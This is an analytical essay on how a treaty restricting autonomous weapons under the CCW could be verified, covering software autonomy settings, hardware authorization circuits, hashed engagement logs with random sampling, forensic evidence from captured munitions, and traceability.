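Suppose a factory builds two loitering munitions with identical hardware. One sends its operator a picture and waits for approval, and the other attacks as soon as it finds a match. The only difference is a software setting that a technician can change in a minute. The CCW has no inspectors, and even inspectors like those who count missiles and look into silos under nuclear arms treaties could not tell the two munitions apart by looking at them.

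A government can check its own weapons much more easily than another state's, because it can read their code. The US directive uses this access by denying the semi-autonomous exemption to any weapon with an autonomous mode, even if that mode is switched off. An international rule could also cover any weapon with such a mode. But foreign governments would still have to trust each state's own reviewers, because states rarely show rivals the software of a weapon they may use against them.

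Engineers could instead use hardware to require a human decision, with a separate circuit that blocks the warhead until it receives a coded command from an operator. An inspector could examine that circuit without seeing the recognition software. But jamming would then disable the weapon, and Ukrainian and Russian engineers have been moving functions on board to avoid that problem. A state could also remove the circuit after the inspection, or have a computer send the command.

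In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the robot arms control committee ICRAC proposed that states log the data and the operator's commands for each engagement. States would give a treaty body a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone altered it. The log would stay secret unless the body asked for it during an investigation.

The fingerprints would make sampling quite effective. If a force carried out 1,000 strikes, 50 of them without a human decision, inspectors who opened 60 logs at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 50. That assumes the force logged all its strikes honestly. A fingerprint shows that nobody has changed a file since it was submitted, but the file may already have been false by then. The log would also look normal if an officer had approved every target after only a glance.

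Investigators can sometimes learn more from a captured weapon. Its memory may hold a recognition model trained on people, which would be strong evidence under the ICRC's proposed ban because the ban covers development as well as use. Evidence from the victims' side is weaker because a soldier's body does not show whether a pilot or a program selected him, and only selection by a program would breach the rule. The unresolved dispute over the Kargu attack in Libya illustrates this difficulty.

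Weak verification is a reason to expect less from a treaty, but not to give it up. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers and most of IHL also lack inspectors. These rules work mainly through the people inside armed forces who write requirements, train crews and refuse illegal orders. Militaries are less likely to follow such rules when they would gain a lot by cheating and suspect their enemy of doing so. The temptation to cheat is greater with autonomous weapons than with blinding lasers, because a secret autonomous mode could keep a weapon working when it is jammed.

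Traceability, the ability to reconstruct later how a weapon came to attack its target, would help most here. The expert group dropped it in September. Drafters in 2027 and 2028 could restore it before they decide whether the instrument is binding, because an army investigating why its own munition hit a farmer's lorry needs the same log as an outside investigator.
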